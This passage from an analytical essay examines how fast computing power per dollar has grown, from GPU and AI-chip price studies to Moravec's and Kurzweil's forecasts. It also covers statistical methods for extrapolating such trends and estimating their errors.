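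A better explanation is that the two groups tracked different chips. AI Impacts wanted the cheapest computing power on the market, so it looked only at the best-value hardware at each date, while Epoch AI fitted its main trend to all the GPUs in its data. When Epoch AI included only the 57 chips that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in the month of their release, it found slower growth of 26% a year, or a tenfold gain in 9.8 years. The 95% interval of 8.5 to 11.7 years overlaps the faster end of AI Impacts' range.

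The remaining difference could easily come from the small samples and from reading a trend off a graph by eye. The use of different kinds of prices may also have contributed. Passmark listed what a chip cost on the day of the ranking, so its figures include old stock that had become cheaper, while Epoch AI's figures are closer to prices at release.

Which rate to use depends on the purpose. The best-value series suits someone who can use any chip. AI developers can't, because they also need large memories and fast links between chips, and they mostly buy a few chip models. Among the 26 GPUs in Epoch AI's data that researchers had used for machine learning, computing power per dollar rose by 40% a year, though with so few chips the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.5 to 3.1 years. Epoch AI suspects that part of this gain came from laboratories switching to better GPUs as their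 budgets grew, which they can do only until they are buying the best. It therefore considers a doubling time of about 2.5 years the more reliable estimate of hardware progress.

The choice of number format can change the result even more. Bergal's 2019 analysis, summarised by Epoch AI, also tracked the best-value GPUs. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years in 16-bit, and every 1.8 years in 16-bit arithmetic that combines a multiplication and an addition in one step. Epoch AI doubts the 1.8-year figure because it is based on nine chips. Using data on 91 GPUs, Epoch AI found a 16-bit doubling time of 2.3 years, not significantly different from its 32-bit result.

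### What AI developers have paid since 2023

All the GPU series so far count a chip once, however many people bought it. Epoch AI took a different approach in its study of purchases from 2023 to 2025, which covers 24 kinds of AI chip. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over all the chips sold. A chip that takes half of the spending therefore has half of the weight. The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year after inflation, or 45% in ordinary dollars.

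Hardly any of this growth came in the first half of the period. Until mid-2024 performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, because buyers kept spending most of their money on one product. The H100 and the closely related H200 still accounted for about 70% of spending in the third quarter of 2024. NVIDIA then released its next generation, Blackwell, with the GB200 and later the GB300. At the end of 2025 these offered 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar. As their share of spending rose from a fifth at the end of 2024 to nearly four-fifths a year later, average performance per dollar roughly doubled. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, compared with a gain of only 23% the year before.

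Because performance per dollar grew in steps, the estimate of 49% a year is less certain than its 90% interval of 36 to 66% suggests. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the 11 quarters between the first and last observations, or about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the flat stretch is at the beginning and the high values are at the end. Epoch AI's figures for the separate chips imply that performance per dollar grew only two or three per cent in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell was already dominant. The interval comes from resampling the same 12 quarters, so it cannot account for how soon another generation of chips will arrive or how good it will be.

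A longer comparison gives some support to the estimate. In 2025 dollars, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2016, and is roughly 200 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 37-fold. Over nine years, this is also 49% a year, although two chips are weak evidence of a trend.

The average also hides large differences between buyers. NVIDIA made a slower chip, the H20, for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for a tenth of all spending in the data in late 2024. Chinese buyers who could get nothing better were several years behind the average in performance per dollar.

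### Speed, price and memory

The speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips grew much faster than their speed per dollar, because their prices rose too. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released between 2007 and 2025. Among the fastest chips of each year, speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 68.7% a year and launch price by 22.7%, which implies growth of about 37% a year in FLOP/s per dollar. Across all the chips for which a price was found, the figure was 41%. The launch prices, which range from $1,300 to $55,000, are rough because NVIDIA seldom publishes them and large customers negotiate their own. The dataset has no usable price for a third of the chips.

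Del Sozzo and colleagues report a higher rate than the 30% they quote from Epoch AI's earlier work on hardware. They combine a chip's ordinary arithmetic units and its tensor cores into one series that always uses whichever is faster, whereas Epoch AI had analysed them separately. They argue that both take up space on the same silicon, so a chip designer can give up some of one to get more of the other. The data that Coyle and Hampton split at 2015, after which GPU progress slowed, are for 32-bit speeds. From 2017 NVIDIA put much of its effort into 16-bit tensor cores, so users running AI programs gained more than those data show.

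But part of the extra gain can't easily recur. Before 2016 NVIDIA's chips had no special hardware for 16-bit numbers, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use the 32-bit speed for those years. They estimate that 16-bit units and then tensor cores raised performance roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain over the 18 years of data equals nearly 14% a year, a large part of the growth they measured.

NVIDIA's account of its progress relies on such changes even more. At a trade show in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 to 20,000 teraFLOP/s. The first number is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second is for 4-bit arithmetic that skips zeros. Speed usually doubles each time the number of bits halves, and skipping zeros doubles the quoted speed again, so the like-for-like gain is closer to 130-fold. That figure doesn't account for the newer chip's higher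 price.

Switching to lower precision can raise a chip's score even on a measure that corrects for precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, a chip of the same design as the GB300's, at 4,500 teraFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 with 4-bit numbers, so halving the precision more than triples its speed instead of doubling it. On a measure that multiplies operations by bits, like the one in Epoch AI's purchase study, the B300 would score 56% higher in 4-bit arithmetic than in 8-bit. If the GB300's score uses the 4-bit speed, some of the jump in 2025 reflects a number format that many programs can't yet use.

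Memory has improved far less. An AI chip has to fetch its data from separate memory chips beside it, and the amount it can fetch per second is its memory bandwidth. In NVIDIA's fastest chips, bandwidth grew by 29.6% a year, but launch prices rose by 22.7% a year, so bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6%. The amount of memory per dollar grew by 5.8%. Growth across all the data-centre chips was a little faster, at 7.8% for bandwidth per dollar and 9.0% for memory per dollar.

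A thousandfold increase per dollar takes about 22 years at the 37% annual rate for arithmetic and about 127 years at the 5.6% rate for memory. These rates are not adjusted for inflation. If general prices rose by 2.5% a year, the adjusted rates would be about 41% and 8%, and the increase would take about 20 and 87 years. Over most of a human lifetime, the cost of running a program limited by arithmetic could therefore fall a thousandfold several times, while the cost of running one limited by memory would fall by less than a thousandfold.

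Which of these limits applies to a program depends on how many operations it performs on each byte of data. The fastest chip of 2007 could perform about 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. The B300 can perform about 290 in 16-bit arithmetic. A program that performs fewer operations per byte than this leaves part of the chip idle, and faster arithmetic doesn't help it. Storing numbers in fewer bits does help, because the same bandwidth delivers twice as many 16-bit numbers as 32-bit ones. But each halving of precision helps only once and loses some accuracy.

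Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic have gained little too. AI Impacts found no progress in 64-bit FLOP/s per dollar over the five years to 2017. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, chips with few 64-bit units improved by 4.9% a year on this measure. NVIDIA's fastest chips used to be the exception, but their 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 has few 64-bit units. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times faster than the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic.

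The table lists the main series, with all rates converted to ordinary annual percentages. The rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues are not adjusted for inflation.

| Source | Period | Measured per dollar | Annual growth | Time per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1940–1980 | MIPS | 41% | 6.7 years |
| Moravec | late 1990s | MIPS | 100% | 3.3 years |
| Gray | 1955–1985 | operations × bits | 35% | 7.6 years |
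| Gray | 1985–1999 | operations × bits | 100% | 3.3 years |
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | 1940–2001 | standard operations | 55% | 5.3 years |
| Nordhaus, 2001 version | 1980–2001 | standard operations | 80% | 3.9 years |
| Nordhaus | 1980s to 1990s | performance on standard tasks | 110% | 3.1 years |
| Nordhaus | 1990s to 2000–2006 | performance on standard tasks | 83% | 3.8 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | long run, to 2008 | MIPS | 51% | 5.6 years |
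| Sandberg and Bostrom | long run, to 2008 | FLOP/s | 35% | 7.7 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2000–2005 | CPU speed on SPEC tests | 57% | 5.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2005–2015 | CPU speed on SPEC tests | 23% | 11 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | CPU speed on SPEC tests | 3% | 71 years |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | 32-bit FLOP/s, best-value GPUs | 15–26% | 10–16 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s, all GPUs | 33% | 8.2 years |
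| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s, GPUs used for machine learning | 40% | 6.9 years |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s, best-value GPUs | 26% | 9.8 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | 16-bit FLOP/s, NVIDIA's fastest chips | 37% | 7.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 2007–2025 | memory bandwidth, NVIDIA's fastest chips | 5.6% | 42 years |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | bit-operations per second, AI chips sold | 49% | 5.8 years |

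### Rising prices in 2026

Computing power per dollar can also fall temporarily, because it depends on prices as well as chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a shortage of memory chips that has raised memory prices, because AI data centres are ordering more than manufacturers can supply. AI chips and the servers around them both need a lot of memory, so the shortage tends to make the whole machine more expensive. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect the shortage to widen the gap between computing speed and memory.

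Their own data and Epoch AI's purchase study both stop at the end of 2025, too early to show the effects of the 2026 shortage. Even with later data, Epoch AI's method would miss some of them, because it gives every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for all the quarters in which it sold. A later rise in the price of one of those other chips wouldn't lower the average.

A single price rise matters less to a long forecast than to a buyer. If the same chips became 30% more expensive, computing power per dollar would drop by 0.38 of a doubling, or about eight months of growth at 49% a year. If the new price level lasted, every crossing date would come about eight months later. If prices later returned to their old path, crossing dates after that point would not change. Price rises lower the growth rate itself only if they continue year after year, as NVIDIA's launch prices have since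 2007.

Rents can change even more without any change in the hardware. AI Impacts found that the hourly price of one type of Amazon server, on a three-year contract paid in advance, fell from $1.17 in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017, so a dollar of rent bought nearly twice as much computing. When demand exceeds supply, rents can rise by as much, and the increase then reflects a shortage of machines rather than an end to improvement in chips. A developer with a fixed budget still gets less computing while the shortage lasts, and Coyle and Hampton's CPU data suggest that this can be a long time. On their single-task floating-point test, computing cost more in 2022 than in 2015.

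## Extrapolating the trend on a semi-log plot

A forecaster with price data and a threshold can find a crossing date in a few minutes by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data and extending it to the threshold. This requires no theory of why computers improve. But the date depends on which machines and years the forecaster includes, and over long periods it depends even more on whether the forecaster fits a straight line or a curve.

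### Fitting the line

The steps are:

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each machine's computing power per dollar and call it y.
2. Find the straight line y = a + b × t, where t is the year, that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. This is the method of least squares.
3. Divide log₁₀ 2, or 0.301, by the slope b to get the doubling time.
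4. Set y to the logarithm of the threshold H and solve for the year: t = (log₁₀ H − a) / b.

If t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the years and the logarithms, the line of best fit has

b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b × t̄

Moravec says that 1 MIPS cost $1,000 in a low-end personal computer in 1990. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives 10 MIPS for personal computers in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. If each machine cost about $1,000, the base-10 logarithms of MIPS per $1,000 are 0, 1, 1.48 and 2. A line fitted to these points rises by 0.284 orders of magnitude a year, which means doubling every 1.06 years. It reaches 8, the logarithm of Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS, in 2018. Small changes to the data move that date by several years.

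| Data in the fit | Doubling time | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, 1993, 1995 and 1997 | 1.06 years | 2018 |
| The same without 1990 | 1.20 years | 2021 |
| All four, plus 500 MIPS in 1998 | 0.96 years | 2015 |
| All four, with the last three machines at $2,000 each | 1.25 years | 2023 |

Each of these versions is defensible. Moravec says AI programs had 500 MIPS available in 1998, but he doesn't give the price of the machines. He also says the personal computers AI researchers used in the 1990s cost a few thousand dollars, so $2,000 may be more accurate than $1,000. The dates span eight years even though every point lies within a factor of 1.6 of its line.

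The starting year has a larger effect on long series. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found growth of over 30% a year since 1900, 55% since 1940 and about 80% since 1980. A millionfold gain would take about 53 years at the first rate, 32 at the second and 24 at the third. The choice of chips also affects the forecast. At the rates Epoch AI found for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, a thousandfold gain would take 30 years for the best-value chips, 24 for all of them and 21 for those used in machine learning.

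A forecaster can also plot the wrong quantity. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec points out that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Research groups had moved from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so their budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. A line fitted in 1990 to the power of AI programs would have been flat and never reached any higher target, but that power grew about 500-fold in the next eight years.

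Finally, the forecaster has to decide where to start the extrapolation. If the newest machine provides only a third of the computing power per dollar that the fitted line predicts, starting from the machine instead of the line puts the date of reaching the threshold 1.6 doubling times later.

### Why large errors look small

Each major division on the vertical axis of Moravec's graph represents a thousandfold increase. A machine with a tenth of the expected computing power per dollar is therefore only a third of a division below the trend, and one that is off by a factor of two is a tenth of a division away.

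The usual measure of fit, R², has the same weakness. It is the share of the variation in the data that the line explains, and in a long series the trend itself accounts for nearly all of that variation. If the points are spread evenly over 12 orders of magnitude and typically miss the line by a factor of three, R² is still about 0.98.

If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, a tenfold error moves the predicted date by less than six years, so the logarithmic scale doesn't mislead someone who only wants a date. But someone who has to buy the hardware in a given year would pay ten times as much.

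The scale also makes it easy to call very different histories exponential. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber, describes a dispute of this kind between Tuomi and Kurzweil. When Tuomi criticised claims of exponential trends in computing, Kurzweil replied by comparing a quarter-MIPS computer he had used in 1967, which cost several million dollars, with a 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000. But Tuomi meant "exponential" strictly, as growth at a constant rate, and had not denied that computers improved enormously. Two machines are enough to calculate an average rate, but an extrapolation also depends on whether growth was speeding up or slowing down by the end, which two machines can't show.

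### Moravec's forecast

Moravec expected 100 million MIPS to cost $1,000 in the 2020s and to reach home computers before 2030. His article has no equation for the trend, so the table combines his three historical doubling times with three starting values from his data. The 1998 value of 500 MIPS is only illustrative because it isn't a price figure.

| Starting value | Doublings needed | Every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
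|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS in 1990 | 26.6 | 2017 | 2030 | 2043 |
| 100 MIPS in 1997 | 19.9 | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 500 MIPS in 1998 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |

Moravec said he was extending "the present rate", which he took to be a doubling every year, but that rate would reach the target in 2016 or 2017. A doubling time of about 18 months fits his stated date better. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, reads his graph as reaching the target around 2020.

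Personal computers soon fell behind the yearly doubling. Grace quotes Moravec as writing in 2009 that a home computer had about 10,000 MIPS. That is a hundredfold gain on 1997, or a doubling every 1.8 years. Yearly doubling would have brought it to about 400,000 MIPS. He now thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which moved the date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence that costs were falling more slowly, although Coyle and Hampton's later data show a slowdown for CPUs.

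The forecast did better than Moravec feared in 2009, because buyers could get their arithmetic from graphics chips instead. To compare those chips with his target, Grace converts MIPS to FLOP/s with a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to data on computers:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

For 100 million MIPS this gives about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, lists prices and speeds for two consumer graphics cards of the time, AMD's RX 7600 at $270 and NVIDIA's RTX 4090 at $1,600. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1,000 bought 8.0 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the AMD card and 5.2 × 10¹³ on the NVIDIA card, both above the converted target. If the performance per dollar of the best-value card had been improving by 26% a year, as in Epoch AI's data, it would have passed the target in about 2019.

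This result depends on a weak conversion from MIPS to FLOP/s. The formula describes general-purpose computers built before 2008, most of them far slower than 100 million MIPS, so Grace is extrapolating a second line on a logarithmic plot. Graphics chips also work differently from those computers, getting their speed by doing the same operation on many numbers at once. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the target is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the RX 7600 falls just short of it. If FLOP/s rises in proportion to MIPS (an exponent of 1 instead of 0.89), the target is 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the card falls short by a factor of 2.9. At 26% growth a year, a card would reach the first target in about 2024 and the second in about 2028.

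The decade Moravec predicted therefore holds across an eightfold uncertainty in the conversion, but not under every combination of assumptions. With the highest target and programs that reach only 40% of a card's peak speed, the date moves to about 2032. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer, which would delay the date. But $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $1,900 in 2023 dollars, which makes the target easier to reach.

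His forecast for memory was much further off. He thought a machine with human-like performance would also need 100 million megabytes, and he expected computers to keep having about one megabyte per MIPS, as they always had. The RTX 4090 has about 24,000 megabytes, roughly a four-thousandth of that requirement. Muehlhauser and Rieber show that growth in memory per dollar had slowed. According to a textbook they quote, the capacity of a memory chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

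### The price at which the threshold counts

In April 2015, Grace estimated that one FLOP/s cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour. Hardware that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power therefore rented for about $3 an hour. She remarked that if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

Moravec's date was later because he required the whole machine to cost $1,000. Grace thought this was far too strict. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for about three years costs $0.16 an hour, while a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years would be worth about $1 million. She therefore expected someone to build such a machine by the time it cost $1 million. At the rate she was using, a tenfold improvement every four years, raising the limit from $1,000 to $1 million brings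 the crossing date forward by 12 years.

Grace put the purchase price of computing at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, which she considered close to the roughly $1 that Moravec's graph implied for 2015. At her price, $1,000 bought a ninetieth of the converted target, and her growth rate would have closed that gap around the start of 2023. Graphics cards had passed the target by then, but her projection was right partly by luck. By AI Impacts' later figures, her price was too high for a buyer who could use GPUs and her growth rate was too fast, so these errors partly cancelled.

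### Kurzweil's curve

Moravec's points curve upward on a semi-log plot, and Kurzweil turned a similar curve into a formula. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 machines and found that the figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The source list for one of his charts, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes Moravec's data file and 1988 book, so Kurzweil's results don't independently confirm Moravec's curve.

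In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derives the curve from a simple model. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the resources that people spend on computing. He assumes that

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

so better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers, with more money behind them, add to knowledge faster. If N were constant, W would grow exponentially. Because N also grows exponentially, the solution is

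W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

which has an exponential inside an exponential. Kurzweil calls this double-exponential growth. On a semi-log plot it appears as an exponential curve rather than a straight line.

The acceleration in this model comes entirely from growing resources. Once spending on computing stops growing, N is constant and the model returns to a straight line on the semi-log plot, with the slope it has reached. The model also assumes that a given amount of computing and money always adds to knowledge in proportion to what people already know, so improvements never get harder to find. Kurzweil rejects other equations that reach infinity at a finite date, because matter and energy appear to be finite. His own curve stays finite at every date but eventually passes every finite limit.

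His formula for the twentieth-century data is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. In 1900 the exponent is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5, and in 2000 it is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4. The first term grows 3.4-fold every century. The slope of this curve gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049.

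Kurzweil put the capacity of one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that of the whole human race at 10²⁶. His formula gives the capacity of one brain for $1,000 in about 2023 and for a cent in about 2037, and that of the human race for $1,000 in about 2049. In a 2001 reply quoted in the forum question *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, however, he expected brain-level hardware for $1,000 by 2020 and the software around 2030. A timeline published with his predictions in the German computer magazine Computerwoche also gives 2020 for 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

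Neither date proved correct. In 2023, $1,000 spent on the RX 7600 bought about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, around 125 times less than the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s threshold. Kurzweil's formula gives that performance for 2016, seven years earlier. The gap is smaller at lower precision. A commenter on the 2023 forum post gives the RTX 4090 a peak of 1,321 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers when it can skip zeros, which is 8.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1,000, still 12 times too low. At 49% growth a year, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in about 2035 if we start from the RX 7600 figure, or 2029 if we start from the RTX 4090 figure.

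The post describes the RX 7600 as on Kurzweil's trend, which is easy to believe when looking at a chart. A chart of his formula from 1900 to 2100 covers 63 orders of magnitude, so a 125-fold error takes up only 3% of its height.

Another of his extrapolations failed sooner. His 2005 book used a 2002 industry roadmap to project exponential growth in processor clock speed from 2001 to 2016. According to Muehlhauser and Rieber, the exponential trend had already broken down in 2004, and actual growth fell well short of the projection.

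Kurzweil's most famous prediction is that what he calls the Singularity, a profound transformation of human capability, will come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s. At that later price, spending $1 trillion a year worldwide would add 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year, a billion times what he assigned to all human brains. AI Impacts sees no reason why the transformation should require a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

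On such a steep curve, the unexplained factor hardly affects the date. A billionfold increase between about 2032 and 2045 requires a doubling every five months, while even Kurzweil's own formula gives a doubling time of nine months for 2040. At 49% growth a year, a billionfold increase would take 52 years. The curve makes almost any threshold seem close, so a forecaster who uses it has little reason to choose the threshold carefully.

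### Testing for faster-than-exponential growth

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the curvature is real. They used six series collected by Koh and Magee, covering data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without cost taken into account. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only machines that outperformed everything before them, so leaving out a machine that set no record wouldn't affect the result.

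Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines by ordinary least squares. This assumes that the trend is straight and that one point's distance from the line gives no information about the next point's. Nagy and colleagues found that the data broke both assumptions. They let nearby errors resemble each other and fitted a more flexible curve

log y = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt))

with natural logarithms, where y is performance and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line on a semi-log plot. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If it is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year and reaches zero at a finite date, when performance would become infinite. For all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so they rejected steady exponential growth.

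Rejecting the straight line doesn't establish Kurzweil's double exponential. Nagy and colleagues also fitted that curve and a line with one bend, where growth changes abruptly from one steady rate to another. They compared the fits using a score that improves with closeness to the data and worsens with each extra parameter. The bent line scored better than the flexible curve on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the flexible curve on four, but the differences were too small to rank the three. All three fit the past closely but diverge widely when extended over the following decades.

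A bent line implies that growth will continue at its latest rate without accelerating further, while a double exponential implies that it will keep accelerating forever. Nordhaus's data suggest a bent line, with the break during the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues didn't trust the bent line much for forecasting either, since a trend that has changed once can change again. They also warned that a model that closely fits past data may not predict well. Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, too early to show much of the slowdown in CPUs after 2005.

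Forecasters have fitted the Koh and Magee data both with curves on which progress explodes and with curves on which it stops. Sandberg used an S-shaped curve in a statistical model of when people could run a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. In his results, the cost of computing approached a floor by about 2040. Hanson objected in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that Sandberg had assumed a type of curve that forces costs to level off soon.

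### A tenfold or a thousandfold gain by 2030

The 2023 forum post argues for a curve like Kurzweil's over the straight lines in recent studies. Its anonymous author fitted the curve to Kurzweil's plot by eye and got a doubling time of 0.93 years for 2023, falling every year. A straight line from 2023 gives roughly a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar by 2030. The author estimates that the curve gives closer to a thousandfold, but stresses that this figure is rough and would not estimate less than a hundredfold. Kurzweil's own formula gives about 260-fold over the same seven years.

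The argument for the curve is that a study of recent GPUs covers only one technology. Each technology starts slowly, accelerates and levels off, and then another replaces it, so a straight line fitted to one technology misses the acceleration across all of them. The author adds that extending a straight line by a decade at any time in the past century would have predicted too little growth.

That claim doesn't hold for the late 1990s. Extending the yearly doubling of that period would have greatly overestimated the computing power per dollar of personal computers in 2009. A former chip designer makes a similar point in a comment, using a later version of the Wikipedia price list that AI Impacts distrusted. Successive hundredfold gains took 6 years (to 2003), 9 years (to 2012) and 11 years (to 2023), so the doubling time rose from 0.9 to 1.7 years. The exact rates aren't very reliable, but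 they show no sign of the acceleration that the curve requires.

Others asked what theoretical reason there was for a double exponential, and how it could continue as transistors approach the size of atoms. The author replied that the curve describes prices as well as chips, and that growing demand could make computing cheaper even if chips improved slowly. One commenter cited reports that 80 to 90% of the price of NVIDIA's scarce AI chips was profit. If competition removed all that profit, computing power per dollar would rise five- to tenfold, but this could happen only once. The former chip designer objected that the reported margin didn't deduct the costs of research and perhaps of testing and packaging. AMD, which made the card the post relies on, had an operating income of only about $0.4 billion on sales of $23 billion in 2023, so it had little room to cut prices.

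So far, the measurements fit the straight line better. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives doubling times of 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning and 2.5 years for GPUs in general, which amount to tenfold and sevenfold gains over seven years. Buyers of AI chips got a 2.5-fold gain between the first quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, which matches steady growth to a tenfold gain in seven years. Over the same period, a doubling time of 0.93 years would have given a nearly eightfold gain, and steady growth to a thousandfold gain in seven years would have given a fifteenfold one. From the end of 2025, reaching a thousandfold gain by 2030 would take another 400-fold increase, or a doubling about every six months.

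## How wrong such extrapolations tend to be

The forecasts by Moravec, Grace and Kurzweil are too few to show how large an error to expect from extending a trend. For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and polyester, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made thousands of hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at a past date and are checked against what followed. They also derived a formula for the size of the errors, which can be used to estimate how likely a trend is to reach a threshold.

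### A trend that wanders

Fitting a straight line on a semi-log plot assumes that costs have a true path and that each year's cost lies a random distance above or below it:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the yearly drift (negative when costs fall), and e_t is that year's deviation, which is independent of other years' deviations. If a shortage makes computing unusually expensive one year, this model predicts that the price will return to the trend line the next year.

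Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by μ plus a random shock n_t. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. The cost has no tendency to return to an earlier trend line, so each shock affects every later year. Shocks in opposite directions partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of time, reaching five times K after 25 years.

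A forecaster who accepts this model starts from the latest cost rather than from a fitted line, and estimates the drift as the average of the past m yearly changes. When these changes are added up, all the costs in between cancel:

μ̂ = (y_t − y_{t−m}) / m

A random walk with drift estimates the growth rate from only the first and last costs. For AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025, this method gave growth of 40% a year, compared with 49% from a fitted line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better than the fitted line on average, especially over short horizons.

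### The error formula

The forecast for τ years ahead is y_t + μ̂τ. The actual value is y_t + μτ plus the shocks of the next τ years. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

Each future shock has a variance of K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies this mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and contributes K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

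error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ part would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The two parts are equal when the forecast covers as long a period as the data. For longer forecasts, the error in the estimated drift contributes more.

Suppose computing power per dollar has grown by 49% a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.40, over ten yearly steps. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily. Their two fitted curves put K, the standard deviation of the yearly logarithmic changes, between 0.26 and 0.32 for this rate. If K is 0.30, the forecast error ten years ahead has a standard deviation of 1.34 in natural logarithms, or a factor of 3.8. Twenty years ahead it is a factor of 10, but at this growth rate an error of that size shifts the date a threshold is reached by only about six years.

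### How well the formula matched the hindcasts

For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from only five yearly changes, so even short series could provide many forecasts. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years and divided each error by the technology's estimated K to pool the errors for different technologies, such as transistors and milk. Because five changes also give a poor estimate of K, the expected squared error rises by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

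The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, so that a good year tends to follow a good year. They added a parameter θ for the share of a shock that carries over:

y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

where v_t is the new shock in year t. With θ at 0.63, the model matched the errors at all 20 horizons to within sampling error. This is weaker support than it seems, because they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors. When they estimated θ from the separate cost series, the average was only about 0.25, and with that value the model failed a test on the distribution of the errors. They say themselves that they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. A forecaster can still use the result by doubling the variance in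 the simple formula. In the example above, the standard deviation 20 years ahead then rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 27.

Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased m, the length of the record used for each forecast, from 4 to 16. They shrank by roughly the amount expected if each technology's drift stays constant. At horizons beyond 11 years, however, costs tended to fall less than forecast. Few of the series are long enough to test such horizons, so this bias could be peculiar to those technologies.

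The choice of technologies probably makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the start couldn't have known. Many of the series are chemical prices from a book published in 1972, so they leave out the oil shocks later that decade.

### Technologies whose costs did not fall

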